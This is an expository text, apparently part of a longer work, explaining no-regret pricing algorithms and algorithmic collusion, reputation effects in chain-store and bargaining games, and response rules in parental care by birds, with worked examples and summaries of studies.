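An algorithm is no-regret if any positive average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the rival does. A common example is exponential weights, which chooses prices at random, with higher probabilities for those that would have earned more so far.

Swap regret is stricter. It measures how much more the algorithm could have earned by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Suppose prices come in steps of 0.1 and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Over four rounds, the rival charges 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the algorithm charges 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The algorithm earns 1.2, while the best single price, 0.5, would have earned 1.0, so it has no regret in the first sense. But if it had charged 0.5 each time it charged 0.4, it would have earned 1.4. Its swap regret is therefore 0.2, or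 0.05 per round. A no-swap-regret algorithm eliminates this kind of loss too over time.

In the simplest version of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, production costs nothing and buyers will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller gets all the sales, and sellers with equal prices split them. A seller with no competitor would charge 1. If two sellers set their prices just once and at the same time, each wants to undercut the other, and the price ends up close to zero.

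Suppose Ana uses a no-regret algorithm, while Ben draws a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round and never looks at hers. If she charges x, she makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average, which is largest when x is 0.5. Because Ben's method never changes, her algorithm can avoid regret only by charging about 0.5 nearly all the time. She then earns 0.25 per round. Ben undercuts her in half of the rounds, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125 per round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

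Ben can do better by charging high prices more often. Suppose he charges a price of 1 in 37 percent of rounds (exactly 1/e). In the others he charges between 0.37 and 1, choosing prices so that the chance he charges more than x is always 0.37/x. At any price x in that range, Ana earns an average of x × 0.37/x, or 0.37, per round. A tiny change to his probabilities can make a price just below 1 her best choice. She then sells only when he charges 1, and earns about 0.37 per round. He sells in the other 63 percent of rounds at an average price of 0.58, and also earns about 0.37 per round. Buyers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same average when they computed the best fixed probabilities for up to 200 price levels.

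Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level even if Ben doesn't find these probabilities, as long as his method earns him at least as much as random pricing. The minimum they can prove is low, under 1 percent of the monopoly price, but unlike the competitive price, it does not shrink towards zero as the steps between prices get smaller.

They also prove that Ana shares in the gain. If Ben earns an average of c per round, he must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. Ana could therefore have earned an average of at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, even if she only split the sale in those rounds. A no-regret algorithm must do about as well in the long run.

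If Ana's algorithm also has no swap regret, it forms an approximate Nash equilibrium with Ben's best fixed probabilities. Either seller could gain at most a negligible amount per round by switching to another algorithm, even one that uses threats. If both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level. The high prices require one seller to respond and the other not to. Ben is in effect the leader, even if he enters the market after Ana.

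An ordinary no-regret algorithm is easier to exploit than a no-swap-regret algorithm. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, describes a game in which a leader can earn at most 0 per round by committing to fixed probabilities, but about 1 by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second. The ordinary algorithm keeps relying on its record from the first half after the leader switches. A no-swap-regret algorithm evaluates each of its actions over the rounds in which it used that action, so this strategy doesn't work against it. In the long run, no leader can earn more against it than by committing to fixed probabilities.

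The pricing model is very simple, with only two sellers and buyers who never buy less because the price has risen. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend their results to markets in which the more expensive seller keeps some customers, but they don't measure how often real sellers price in these ways.

### Looking for retaliation

Economists commonly define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices high. On this view, if prices are high without threats, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit. Some pricing software fits the definition. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, learning algorithms cut their prices after a rival did and then slowly raised them again, without being programmed to do so. Hartline compares this behaviour to tit for tat.

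A regulator could look for such behaviour by having one seller cut its price and watching what the other does. In the example above, this test would miss the cause of the high prices. Ben wouldn't react to a cut by Ana. If he cut his price for long enough, her algorithm would lower hers, but only because that had become more profitable, as it would for any competitive seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats.

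Hartline reviews several other simulations with similar results, in which algorithms with no memory of past prices still charged more than the competitive price. These algorithms can't punish a price cut they don't remember. They reach high prices through statistical mistakes, because they treat their profits as if they came from an unchanging market even though the rival is also learning.

It would be hard to forbid sellers to ignore their rivals' prices, since a shop that keeps to a printed price list also ignores them. Hartline instead favours checking each seller's swap regret and counting the seller as competitive if that regret approaches zero over time. Sellers can meet this standard with known algorithms whatever their rivals do, and a regulator can check it from sales data without seeing the sellers' code.

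In the example, Ana would pass the check and Ben would fail it. The check holds Ana's prices fixed, like the open-loop comparisons described at the start. Her algorithm charges just under 1 in nearly every round, so by this calculation Ben could have earned almost 1 per round, instead of 0.37, by always charging slightly less. If he had done so, her algorithm would have lowered its prices. Ben fails because he has correctly taken her response into account.

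The data can't distinguish a seller who leads deliberately from one who has set a high price without knowing whether it is a good idea. Hartline calls both non-competitive but leaves open whether either is colluding, accepting that people may disagree.

The check also needs a lot of data, and the number of rounds required quadruples each time the regulator halves the regret it will tolerate. In its original form, the check requires sellers to try every price occasionally, although Hartline, Wang and Zhang relaxed some of the assumptions in 2025. They found in a simulation that colluding sellers can pass if the regulator doesn't know their costs, because a high price may look competitive for a seller whose costs are high.

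## Bargaining and market entry against an opponent who may never yield

Ben can lead in the output game without being committed to a fixed output. If Ana thinks he might be someone who never changes his output, he can gain by acting like that person. Economists call this building a reputation.

### The chain store

Suppose Ana owns a chain of shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local shopkeeper decides whether to open a rival shop. If the shopkeeper does, Ana can share the market or fight by cutting her prices until both lose money. Later shopkeepers know what happened in earlier towns. The payoffs below fit the model of this situation in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

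| | Ana gets | Shopkeeper gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Shopkeeper stays out** | 2 | 0 |
| **Shopkeeper enters, Ana shares** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Shopkeeper enters, Ana fights** | −1 | −1/2 |

Ana will never fight if everyone reasons backward from the last town, even though fighting the first few shopkeepers who enter seems an obvious way to scare off the rest. In the 20th town, nobody is left to scare, so she will share, and the last shopkeeper will enter. In the 19th, fighting would leave her 1 worse off and could not change what happens in the 20th, so she will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 shopkeepers therefore enter, and Ana gets nothing, although she would have had 40 if they had all stayed out.

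This method of reasoning from the end of a game is called backward induction. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, accepted the logic but found the result implausible, and wrote of a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He thought explaining how people actually behave would require a theory of limited rationality. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even if Ana had fought 19 shopkeepers in a row, the 20th should still be completely confident that she would share.

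The same reasoning rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The argument requires a last round, but the players don't have to know exactly when it will come. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, notes that the argument still works if the game will end at some unknown time before a fixed date, but fails if the game has a constant chance of ending after each round.

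### A small chance that the incumbent always fights

Kreps and Wilson keep the 'last town' but have the shopkeepers believe there is a small chance that Ana is tough, meaning that she prefers fighting to sharing and so fights everyone who enters. In fact she is ordinary and has the payoffs in the table. A tough incumbent is like someone who has made a binding threat, because she acts only when a shopkeeper enters and always fights.

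If Ana shares once, she proves she is ordinary, and every later shopkeeper will enter. Fighting costs her 1 but keeps them in doubt. Suppose the shopkeepers start by thinking there is a 10 percent chance she is tough. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, the first 17 stay out, because even an ordinary Ana would probably fight them to protect her reputation.

The 18th shopkeeper enters. An ordinary Ana now fights with probability 1/3, so the total chance of a fight is

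0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4,

and the shopkeeper gains 0.1 on average by entering. If Ana fights, the next shopkeeper raises the probability that she is tough to 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. At that level, entering and staying out are equally good, and the 19th shopkeeper does each half the time.

Ana has to be unpredictable at this stage. If an ordinary Ana were certain to fight the 18th shopkeeper, the 19th would learn nothing from a fight and would still think her only 10 percent likely to be tough, so she would gain nothing by fighting. If an ordinary Ana were certain to share, a fight would prove that she was tough, so fighting would be well worthwhile.

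| Initial chance that Ana is tough | Shopkeepers who are sure to stay out | An ordinary Ana's average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 34 |
| 3 in 10 | 19 | 38 |

Such a small doubt is enough because fights quickly make it larger. A shopkeeper enters only if the chance of a fight is at most one half. A tough Ana always fights, so if a fight then happens, the probability that she is tough becomes

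(earlier probability) / (chance of a fight),

which is at least twice what it was. Starting from 1 in 1,000, it passes one half after at most nine fights, and then nobody enters. This number doesn't depend on how many towns there are. If Ana had shops in 1,000 towns, the same doubt would protect all but the last nine.

The game has other equilibria besides this solution. In one, shopkeepers treat a fight as a sign of weakness, so Ana has no reason to fight. Kreps and Wilson exclude such equilibria by assuming that fighting never makes an incumbent seem less tough.

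Milgrom and Roberts reach similar results with a different kind of doubt. Their entrants suspect that the incumbent is following a simple rule, either always to fight or always to share. As this suspicion becomes very small, fights become very rare, but the threat of one can still keep entrants out. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's suggestion that Ana might deter entry even if every shopkeeper knew she was ordinary, as long as they weren't sure that the others knew it. Each shopkeeper would then have to allow for the possibility that she would fight to impress the others.

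Many economists had argued that firms don't cut prices to drive out rivals, because doing so is expensive and a rival who knows the low prices are temporary can wait for them to end. Milgrom and Roberts reply that the price cuts may be aimed at firms that haven't entered yet. They cite the "fighting ships" that established shipping lines used against newcomers in the early 20th century, and the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was the established brand. Procter & Gamble stopped expanding there and did not enter New York City. Milgrom and Roberts admit it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines meant to deter others.

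A successful reputation leaves even less evidence. In the example with a 10 percent doubt, there are no fights in the first 17 towns, whether Ana is tough or ordinary. Ben's hundred crossings of the bridge present the same difficulty, because nobody tested whether he would brake.

### Patience and observation

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, extend the idea beyond chain stores. In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all earlier play. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine prove that a patient enough player then gets nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would from a real commitment to that action.

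Without this doubt, the outcome is much harder to predict. In the lecture slides *Reputation*, Manea contrasts the result with an earlier theorem for games in which everyone knows the long-lived player's payoffs. In those games, a wide range of outcomes is possible in equilibrium, including some that are much worse for that player.

In the output game, Ben's best commitment is to produce 54 units. Suppose he meets a new rival each round, they choose their outputs at the same time, and rivals initially see a 1 in 1,000 chance that he always produces 54. If a rival thinks he is at least 95 percent likely to produce 54 in the current round, her best reply is at most about 28 units, so he earns at least 1,385 by producing 54. If she thinks 54 is less likely than that and he produces it anyway, the probability that rivals assign to his being committed rises by a factor of at least 1/0.95. This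 can happen at most 134 times, because one more increase would push the probability above 100 percent. If he always produces 54, he therefore earns more in every other round than the 1,296 he would get in a single round of simultaneous choice with no possibility of commitment.

He has to be patient because those 134 rounds may earn him nothing. If he values each round at 99.99 percent of the one before, and the 134 rounds all come at the start, they account for just over 1 percent of the game's total value. At 99 percent, they account for about three quarters of it, and the guarantee is worth little. The chain store needs much less patience. With the payoffs in the table, an ordinary Ana gives up her reputation at the first entry only if she values the next town at less than a third of the present one.

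Opponents also have to be able to see what the player would do. When players move in turn, Fudenberg and Levine have to weaken their result, because two different strategies can look the same. This doesn't hurt Ana, since she wants the shopkeepers to stay away. But if she wanted a reputation for selling good products and customers didn't trust her enough to buy any, she would have no way to show them that her products were good.

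### When both sides may be stubborn

The shopkeepers have no reputations of their own to protect, but Kreps and Wilson also study an incumbent who repeatedly faces the same entrant, who may be someone who keeps entering however often the incumbent fights. An ordinary incumbent and an ordinary entrant may then fight for a long time, each losing money and hoping the other will give up first. Kreps and Wilson compare this to a game of Chicken.

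*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the same idea to bargaining. Suppose Ana and Ben have inherited a house and can sell it only when they agree on how to divide the money. Each demands 60 percent. Each is either a stubborn person, who always demands 60 percent and refuses anything less, or a flexible one, who will accept 40 percent if that is better than waiting. Neither knows which the other is.

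If Ana is flexible and suggests an equal split, Ben learns that she is flexible, because a stubborn person would never suggest it. She still thinks that he may be stubborn, so if he keeps demanding 60 percent, she has little reason to wait. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, the first to reveal that they are flexible accepts the other's demand almost immediately. Each side therefore effectively has only two choices, to hold out or to give way.

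As a result, the order and timing of offers barely affect the outcome once both sides have made their opening demands. By contrast, in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the standard theory of bargaining between people who know everything about each other, small differences in how long each side waits for its turn can change the outcome a lot.

### The rate of giving way

Let a be the share each side demands and r the discount rate, at which money loses value for them as they wait. If Ana is flexible, she can give way now and get 1 − a. Waiting for a short time dt costs her r(1 − a)dt. But if Ben gives way at a rate λ, he will do so in that time with probability λdt, and she will then gain a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

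In equilibrium, the cost and the expected gain must be equal. If waiting were clearly better, flexible players would never give way, and if it were clearly worse, they would all give way immediately. So

r(1 − a) = λ(2a − 1), which gives λ = r(1 − a) / (2a − 1).

With a = 0.6 and r = 0.05, λ = 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.1. Each side concedes at a rate of about 10 percent per period, which is just enough to make the other willing to wait.

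This can't continue forever, because only flexible people give way. If Ben has a probability z of being stubborn and doesn't give way at the very start, the probability that he is still holding out after t periods is e^(−λt). When this has fallen to z, only a stubborn Ben would still be holding out. That happens at

T = −ln(z) / λ.

Suppose Ana is stubborn with probability 5 percent and Ben with probability 1 percent. T is then about 30 periods for her and 46 for him. But Abreu and Gul show that the two times must be equal. If holding out until period 30 proved that Ana was stubborn, a flexible Ben would give way at that moment. A flexible Ana would therefore never give way just before it, so holding out until then would not prove that she was stubborn.

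The times become equal if Ben gives way at the start with probability 0.8. If he doesn't, the probability that he is stubborn rises from 1 percent to 0.01/0.2, or 5 percent, the same as hers. From then on, each gives way at a rate of 0.1 per period, for up to about 30 periods.

| Ana stubborn | Ben stubborn | Ben gives way at once | A flexible Ana gets on average | A flexible Ben gets on average |
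|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 4% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 1% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 0.596 | 0.40 |

With equal demands and discount rates, the probability that Ben gives way at once depends only on the ratio of Ana's chance of being stubborn to his. Ana would have the same advantage if her chance were 0.5 percent and his were 0.1 percent. In either case she is almost certainly flexible, and she gains only because Ben is even more likely to be flexible.

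### The cost of copying a stubborn person

In the first row of the table, each side gets 0.40 on average, the same as they would get by giving way immediately. Together they lose 20 percent of the value of the house through delay. Only 1 pair in 400 (5 percent of 5 percent) can never agree because both sides are stubborn. In about 90 percent of pairs, both sides are flexible and could have split the money equally on the first day. They delay because each is pretending to be stubborn, and neither can stop without giving the other the larger share.

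Ana and Ben get stuck because neither will give way, unlike the responsive drivers at the bridge, who kept giving way to each other. Most of these deadlocks are short, and half end within about 3.5 periods. Larger demands make them much longer, because someone who gives way gets less and so loses less by waiting. If both demand 80 percent, the rate at which each gives way falls from 0.1 to about 0.017, half the deadlocks last more than 20 periods, and the loss rises to 60 percent.

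Holding out is weak evidence of stubbornness at first. If Ben starts with a 5 percent chance of being stubborn and doesn't give way, the probability rises to 14 percent after 10 periods and 37 percent after 20. It reaches 50 percent after 23 periods, and until then Ben is more likely to be imitating a stubborn person than to be one.

There would be hardly any delay if only one side could be stubborn. Levin (2006) explains in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of notes on the model, that a patient player who alone can build a reputation tends to get their way. When both sides can build one, a player who admits to being flexible also concedes, so neither wants to do it first and agreement is delayed.

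### Impatience and rare stubbornness

The two sides may also differ in patience. Ben's rate of giving way has to be just high enough to keep Ana waiting, so it depends on her discount rate, not his. Suppose Ana is less patient, with a discount rate of 0.1 to Ben's 0.05, both demand 60 percent, and each is stubborn with probability 5 percent. Ben then gives way at a rate of 0.2 and Ana at 0.1. If neither gave way, Ana would become certain that Ben is stubborn in half the time he would need to become certain about her. To make up for this, she has to give way at the start with probability 0.78. In general, a player is in a weaker position if they are less patient, are less likely to be stubborn, or demand more.

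As stubbornness becomes rarer, Ana's position gets worse. If each side has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stubborn, she gives way immediately 99 percent of the time, so there is almost no delay. Abreu and Gul prove that delay usually disappears as the chances of being stubborn approach zero. If people can imitate stubborn types with many different demands, they choose demands that are nearly compatible, and their shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, so Ana would get about a third of the money and Ben two thirds.

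An exception occurs when the two sides are exactly alike and have only one demand they can imitate. Neither side then has a reason to give way first, and the 20 percent loss remains however rare stubborn people are. The size of the loss therefore depends less on the 5 percent in the example than on the assumption that Ana and Ben are equally matched.

One objection to the theory is that a tiny chance of irrational behaviour determines the whole outcome. Abreu and Gul accept this, but answer that Rubinstein's theory has the same weakness, because its outcome depends on slight impatience between offers. They also argue that a small initial doubt can grow large as people watch each other hold out.

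A more specific problem is that stubborn people may not be completely stubborn. Abreu and Gul discuss someone who always demands a certain share but will accept 80 percent of it. A flexible player could imitate the demand and then reveal their flexibility by refusing an offer that this person would have taken. Revealing flexibility might then no longer mean giving way, and the details of how the two sides make offers could matter again.

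### An experiment with stubborn computers

The theory is hard to test on real negotiations because nobody knows how likely each side thinks the other is to be stubborn. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, instead tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory, with computers playing the stubborn types. Participants faced the possibility that their opponent would never lower its demand, and the experimenters could see whether people started making the same demands as the computers.

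People did imitate the computers, as the theory predicts. Since people were free to give way and the computers weren't, this is direct evidence of responsive players imitating unresponsive ones. Embrey and colleagues also found signs that some people instead opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with the computers' demand. For example, if the computers had asked for 60 percent, such a person would have asked for 40.

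People made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and they held out longer before reaching agreement. The aggressive demands could explain part of the delay, because the model predicts longer deadlocks when demands are larger. Some participants may also have been stubborn themselves, or have suspected that other people were, so the computers may not have been the only source of doubt about whether an opponent would yield. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful where it is well established why some bargainers are stubborn.

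## Animals that adjust to a partner and animals that do not

Two birds feeding one brood have a conflict like that of two people dividing the money from a house, although the birds can't make offers. Every insect either parent brings helps the chicks of both, but only the bird that fetched it spends the energy, so each parent would do best if its partner did most of the work. In some species each parent feeds the chicks more than 20 times an hour, which gives the two many chances to adjust to each other.

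A parent compensates if it works harder when its partner does less, so its response slope is negative. Compensation is full at a slope of −1 and partial at slopes between −1 and 0. A parent matches if its effort rises and falls with its partner's, so its slope is positive. *Flexible females*, a study of burying beetles, uses the term "sealed-bid decision" for an effort that a parent sets regardless of its partner's effort. This is an unresponsive strategy, with a slope of 0.

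### Why adjusting can reduce care

In a model that Houston and Davies published in 1985, each parent inherits a fixed level of effort, which evolution shapes over many generations. Taylor and Day (2003), in *Stability in negotiation games and the emergence of cooperation*, write a parent's payoff in this model as

B(x + y) − K(x),

where x is the parent's own effort and y is its partner's. The benefit B depends on the total effort and grows more slowly as the total rises. The cost K depends only on the parent's own effort and grows faster as that rises. In equilibrium, a little more effort would bring a parent exactly as much benefit as cost, so the two rates of change are equal: B′(x + y) = K′(x). Taylor and Day use the example B(z) = z/(1 + z) and K(x) = x², which gives an effort of 0.233 for each parent.

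In *Incorporating rules for responding into evolutionary games*, McNamara, Gasson and Houston (1999) replaced the fixed effort with an inherited response rule. In Taylor and Day's version, the rule is a straight line, x = ρ + sy, where x is the parent's effort, y is its partner's effort, s is the response slope, and ρ is the parent's effort if its partner does nothing. Suppose the female's rule is 0.4 − ⅔y and the male's is 0.3 − ½y. If she starts at 0.4, he responds with 0.1. She then drops to 0.33, he rises to 0.13, and they settle at 0.3 for her and 0.15 for him.

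This ability to adjust can leave the chicks with less food. Suppose the male's slope is −½. If the female does one more unit of work, he does half a unit less, so the chicks gain only half a unit while she bears the full cost. If she does one unit less, he makes up half of it. Her condition for equilibrium is now

(1 + s) B′(x + y) = K′(x),

where s is his slope. With s = −½, extra work brings her only half the benefit that it would with an unresponsive partner, so she stops sooner. If her slope is also −½, he has the same reason to hold back. Matching has the opposite effect, because a parent that works harder gets more work out of its partner too.

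| Response slope of both parents | Effort of each | Total for the chicks | Payoff to each parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 0.149 | 0.297 | 0.207 |
| 0 (fixed effort) | 0.233 | 0.466 | 0.264 |
| +½ | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.284 |
| Close to +1 | 0.348 | 0.696 | 0.289 |

In this example, a parent raising the brood alone would also choose an effort of 0.297, so the chicks of two parents with slopes of −½ get no more care than the chicks of one. If both parents compensated more strongly, the chicks would be better off with a single parent.

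The amount of care depends on which slopes evolve. Taylor and Day showed that many rules are stable, contrary to the conclusion of McNamara and colleagues that there is only one and that it leads to less care than fixed effort. In a population where every bird has a slope of −½ and an effort of 0.149, any bird that responds to 0.149 with 0.149 gets the same payoff as the others, even if it would give 0.149 whatever its partner did. Natural selection therefore doesn't distinguish between these rules as long as they are rare. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* notes that the stable rules include the unresponsive one, which has a slope of 0. The care that the stable rules produce ranges from less than fixed effort to more.

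Taylor and Day simulated 45,000 individuals with varied rules to find out which of these rules would win. The population usually moved towards more care than fixed effort produces. They argue that this happens because individuals with rare cooperative rules do well when they meet each other and lose little against everyone else. Rare selfish rules can spread too, but only if the individuals who follow them hurt others more than themselves, and this also helps the cooperative individuals.

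Other models still predict too little care. In *Sexual conflict over parental investment in repeated bouts* (Lessells and McNamara, 2012), parents respond to the chicks' weight, which reflects the care so far, and don't observe each other's effort. Parents who look after the brood together provide less care at first, more at the end, and less overall than parents who each look after part of it alone. *Conditional Cooperation and Turn-Taking in Parental Care* describes a model with a better outcome, in which care consists of separate visits instead of continuous effort, and parents can take turns, each visiting again only after the other has visited.

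### Response rules in simulated birds

Zheng, Weissing and Baldan (2025), in *The evolution of negotiation strategies diversifies parental cooperation*, simulated every nest in a population of 500 birds instead of solving equations for a typical pair. In each season, the birds pair up at random and feed their chicks for 100 hours. A bird's feeding rate F in each hour depends on its partner's rate P in the hour before:

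F = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(P − α))).

Both rates are in feeds per minute, and F can't exceed 1. Birds inherit α and β from their parents, with occasional mutations. A bird matches its partner if β is positive and compensates if β is negative, and the slope of its response at its steepest is β/4. The threshold α is the partner's rate at which the bird feeds at half its maximum. Finding food depends on luck, and each bird responds to the food its partner actually delivered.

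Feeding the chicks improves their chances but lowers the parent's chance of surviving to the next season, from 67 percent if it does nothing to about 9 percent if it feeds at the maximum rate.

When Zheng and colleagues allowed only fixed rates to evolve, every run settled at about 0.53 feeds per minute for each parent. When response rules could evolve, runs with identical starting conditions ended differently. The feeding rates below come from one example of each outcome, and the chicks' survival follows from the model's formula.

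| Outcome | Share of runs | How the parents respond | Feeds per minute | Total | Chicks that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates (for comparison) | – | Neither responds | 0.53 and 0.53 | 1.06 | 64% |
| Roughly equal care | 52% | Both match | 0.58 and 0.64 | 1.22 | 73% |
| Care biased to one sex | 30% | One matches, one compensates | 0.35 and 1.00 | 1.35 | 80% |
| Single-parent care | 12% | Both compensate, with different thresholds | 0 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% |
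| Oscillation | 6% | Both compensate, with similar thresholds | Both swing between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 60% |

If both parents match, a disturbance fades. Suppose both slopes are ½ and the female has an unlucky hour and delivers 0.2 fewer feeds per minute than usual. The male cuts his rate by 0.1 in the next hour, she cuts hers by 0.05 the hour after, and within a few hours both are back to normal. This works like tit for tat, except that a single bad hour doesn't set off a long run of retaliation, because the responses are gradual.

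Suppose that, under biased care, the female compensates for changes in her partner's effort and the male matches them. He gains little from working harder because she would respond by feeding less, but she has a strong reason to keep feeding because he would also cut back if she did. His threshold is so high that even when she feeds at the maximum rate, he feeds at only about a third of that rate. Zheng and colleagues describe the compensating sex as exploited. The two sexes were identical at the start, and the female was exploited in half of these runs and the male in the other half.

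Each brood gets the most food under biased care, but the population has fewer broods because the sex that works harder dies younger, leaving many birds of the other sex without a mate. In the example runs, there were 140 pairs under biased care and 230 under equal care. With five chicks per pair, about 560 survive each season under biased care and about 840 under equal care.

When both parents compensate, the result depends on their thresholds. The table shows the results when β is −10 for both parents, both start at 0.5, and there is no randomness.

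| Hour | Male with threshold 0.8 | Female with threshold 0.2 | Each of two parents with threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Each parent stops feeding the young once its partner's share passes a threshold. The male's threshold is high, so he keeps feeding unless the female does a lot. Hers is low, so she stops as soon as he does a little, and by the third hour he is doing all the feeding. Two parents with the same threshold both cut back after an hour of heavy feeding and both rush to make up for an hour of light feeding. Drivers who each do the opposite of the other have the same problem if they slow down at the same moment, because both then speed up.

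Equal care was the most common outcome but the least permanent. Zheng and colleagues ran 100 simulations for a million seasons. The pattern of care changed in 20 of them, always from equal care to biased or single-parent care. If about half of the runs had equal care at first, roughly two in five of those lost it. Matching protects a pair against a bad hour, but a different rule can still eventually spread through the population.

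Equal care was also less common when the chicks needed less food, and with some other assumptions about how work affects the parents' survival.

### Why the simulations differ from the earlier mathematics

In much of the earlier theory, partial compensation is necessary for two parents to keep sharing the work. If a parent compensated fully, its partner could stop working without harming the chicks. In the simulations, effective cooperation always relied on matching, and compensation by one or both sexes led to unequal care or oscillation.

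Zheng and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but they suggest four possible reasons. Most of the mathematical models use a simple payoff formula that leaves out factors such as the shortage of mates. They usually assume that parents settle their efforts before they start caring for the young and lose nothing by negotiating, whereas the simulated birds negotiate by feeding. Many omit chance variation in what each parent delivers. And they often include a different and wider range of response rules than the simulation, whose S-shaped curves exclude turn-taking, for example.

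The simulations disagree less with Taylor and Day's version of the mathematics. Under their equilibrium condition, as in the simulations, two matching parents provide more care than two with fixed efforts, and two compensating parents provide less. The equations do not determine which slopes will evolve, and details such as luck and mate shortages can affect this.

### Changing what one parent does

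Researchers have to change a partner's work and record what the other bird does to measure a real bird's response slope. They have weighted or clipped birds' feathers, altered their hormones, given them extra food, temporarily removed them, or played them recordings of begging chicks. According to *Turn taking is not restricted by task specialisation*, partial compensation is the most common result, but responses range from none to matching.

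Baldan, Beccardi and colleagues (2023), in *Repeatable negotiation rules?*, removed one parent from each of 51 pied flycatcher nests in central Spain. They filmed each nest for an hour when the chicks were ten days old, then caught the first parent to enter and kept it in a cotton bag. An hour later, they filmed the remaining parent for another hour. The remaining parent was female at 21 nests and male at 30.

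Females fed about 20 percent more often after losing their partner, while males barely changed. Because the two sexes had been feeding at similar rates, this implies an average response slope of about −0.2 for females. To compensate fully, they would have had to double their feeding rate.

The next year, Baldan and colleagues repeated the test on the 25 birds that had returned to breed, all with new partners. They estimated repeatability, the share of variation in responses that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It was 0.90 for females, with a plausible range of 0.56 to 1.00. A female that had compensated strongly for one male tended to do the same for the next, as expected if each female kept her own response rule when she changed partners.

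The estimate for males was 0.27, but the range was 0 to 0.88, so males may be almost as consistent as females. Only nine females and sixteen males took the second test. The removal was also short, and Baldan and colleagues point out that males might respond to a longer one.

A removal experiment can't show whether the remaining parent is responding to its partner's absence or only to the chicks' greater hunger. In the second case, it is using a feedback strategy, with the brood's hunger as the state. Handicapping a parent has another drawback, because its partner may see it as a poor mate whose chicks are worth less effort.

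Meade, Nam and colleagues (2011), in *An Experimental Test of the Information Model for Negotiation of Biparental Care*, avoided both problems by making one parent work harder. They hid speakers at the nests of long-tailed tits near Sheffield, England, and played begging calls whenever a chosen parent came to feed the chicks alone. That parent fed more often, and the researchers recorded what its partner did. They tested 29 nests soon after hatching, 23 about a week after hatching and 14 shortly before the chicks left.

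Meade and colleagues expected a parent's response to its mate to depend on how much it knew about the chicks. A parent that can't see how hungry the chicks are may treat its mate's hard work as a sign that they need more food. Soon after hatching, the female spends much of her time sitting on the chicks and often takes food from the male to pass on, so he knows less than she does. As predicted, males at this stage fed more when their mate did, while females didn't change significantly. After about a week, both parents could see most of the brood, so Meade and colleagues expected each parent to feed less when its mate fed more. Instead, both sexes fed more.

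This is fairly good evidence of matching. If one parent brings more food, the chicks should become less hungry, so a partner that responded only to hunger would have fed less. But the comparison period always came before the begging calls, so anything that made both parents feed more as the session went on would also look like matching.

### The blue tit experiment

Bründl, Lejeune and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental support for partial compensation, not matched, partner response rules*, changed the number of chicks instead of targeting one parent. They worked with blue tits in the French Pyrenees, where broods had six chicks on average. They moved chicks between neighbouring nests so that each brood had two more chicks than normal on one day and two fewer on another. They also filmed the nests on normal days before and after, and had data from 47 to 51 nests for each condition.

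Parents fed their chicks about 22 times an hour on normal days. The rate rose by 18 percent with extra chicks and fell by 23 percent with fewer, and males and females changed by similar amounts. When one female changed her rate by one feed per hour more than another, her partner's change was also larger, by about 0.45 feeds per hour, and this figure was nearly the same for larger and smaller broods.

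Bründl and colleagues argue that the figure would be close to 1 if males copied their better-informed partners. They interpret the lower value as partial compensation, because it means birds whose partners changed little tended to change more than their partners did. About half of the males increased their feeding more than the female did when the brood was larger.

But 0.45 isn't a response slope, because both parents had the same extra chicks to feed. If only the female's work had been changed, a figure of +0.45 would show that the male was matching her. With both parents affected, it could arise even if neither responded to the other. Suppose each parent's change in feeding is the sum of a shared part, such as how loudly the chicks beg, and a part of its own, such as luck in finding caterpillars. If the shared part accounts for 45 percent of the variation, the figure will be 0.45.

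Bründl and colleagues acknowledge that the parents may be responding to the chicks instead of each other. They adjusted for brood size and normal feeding rates. They also compared birds with random partners from other nests and found almost no relationship between their changes. This shows that mates' changes are related, but sharing a brood would be enough to explain that. Their stronger argument is that earlier experiments on blue tits, which removed or handicapped one parent, also found partial compensation.

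### Can compensating parents share the work equally?

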